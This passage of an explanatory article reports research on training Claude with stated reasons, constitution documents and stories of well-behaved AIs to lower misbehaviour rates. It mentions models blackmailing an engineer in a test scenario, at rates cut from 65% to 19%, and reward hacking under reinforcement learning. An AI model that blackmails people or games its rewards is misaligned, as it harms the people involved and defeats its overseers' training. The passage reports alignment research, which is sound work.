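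One explanation is that the same good behaviour is consistent with many goals, and stated reasons help to distinguish them. A model that refuses to blackmail an engineer might care about the engineer, or might have learned to refuse in stories of that kind. The quality of the examples also mattered. Claude had rewritten the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%. Rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice or both, so the experiment can't show how much the reasons alone contributed.

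Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The combination cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

Reinforcement learning that rewards bad behaviour is a harder test, and giving reasons made little difference in experiments by Khursheed, Morris and Roger. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking under these conditions, and they say that developers still need a way to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.
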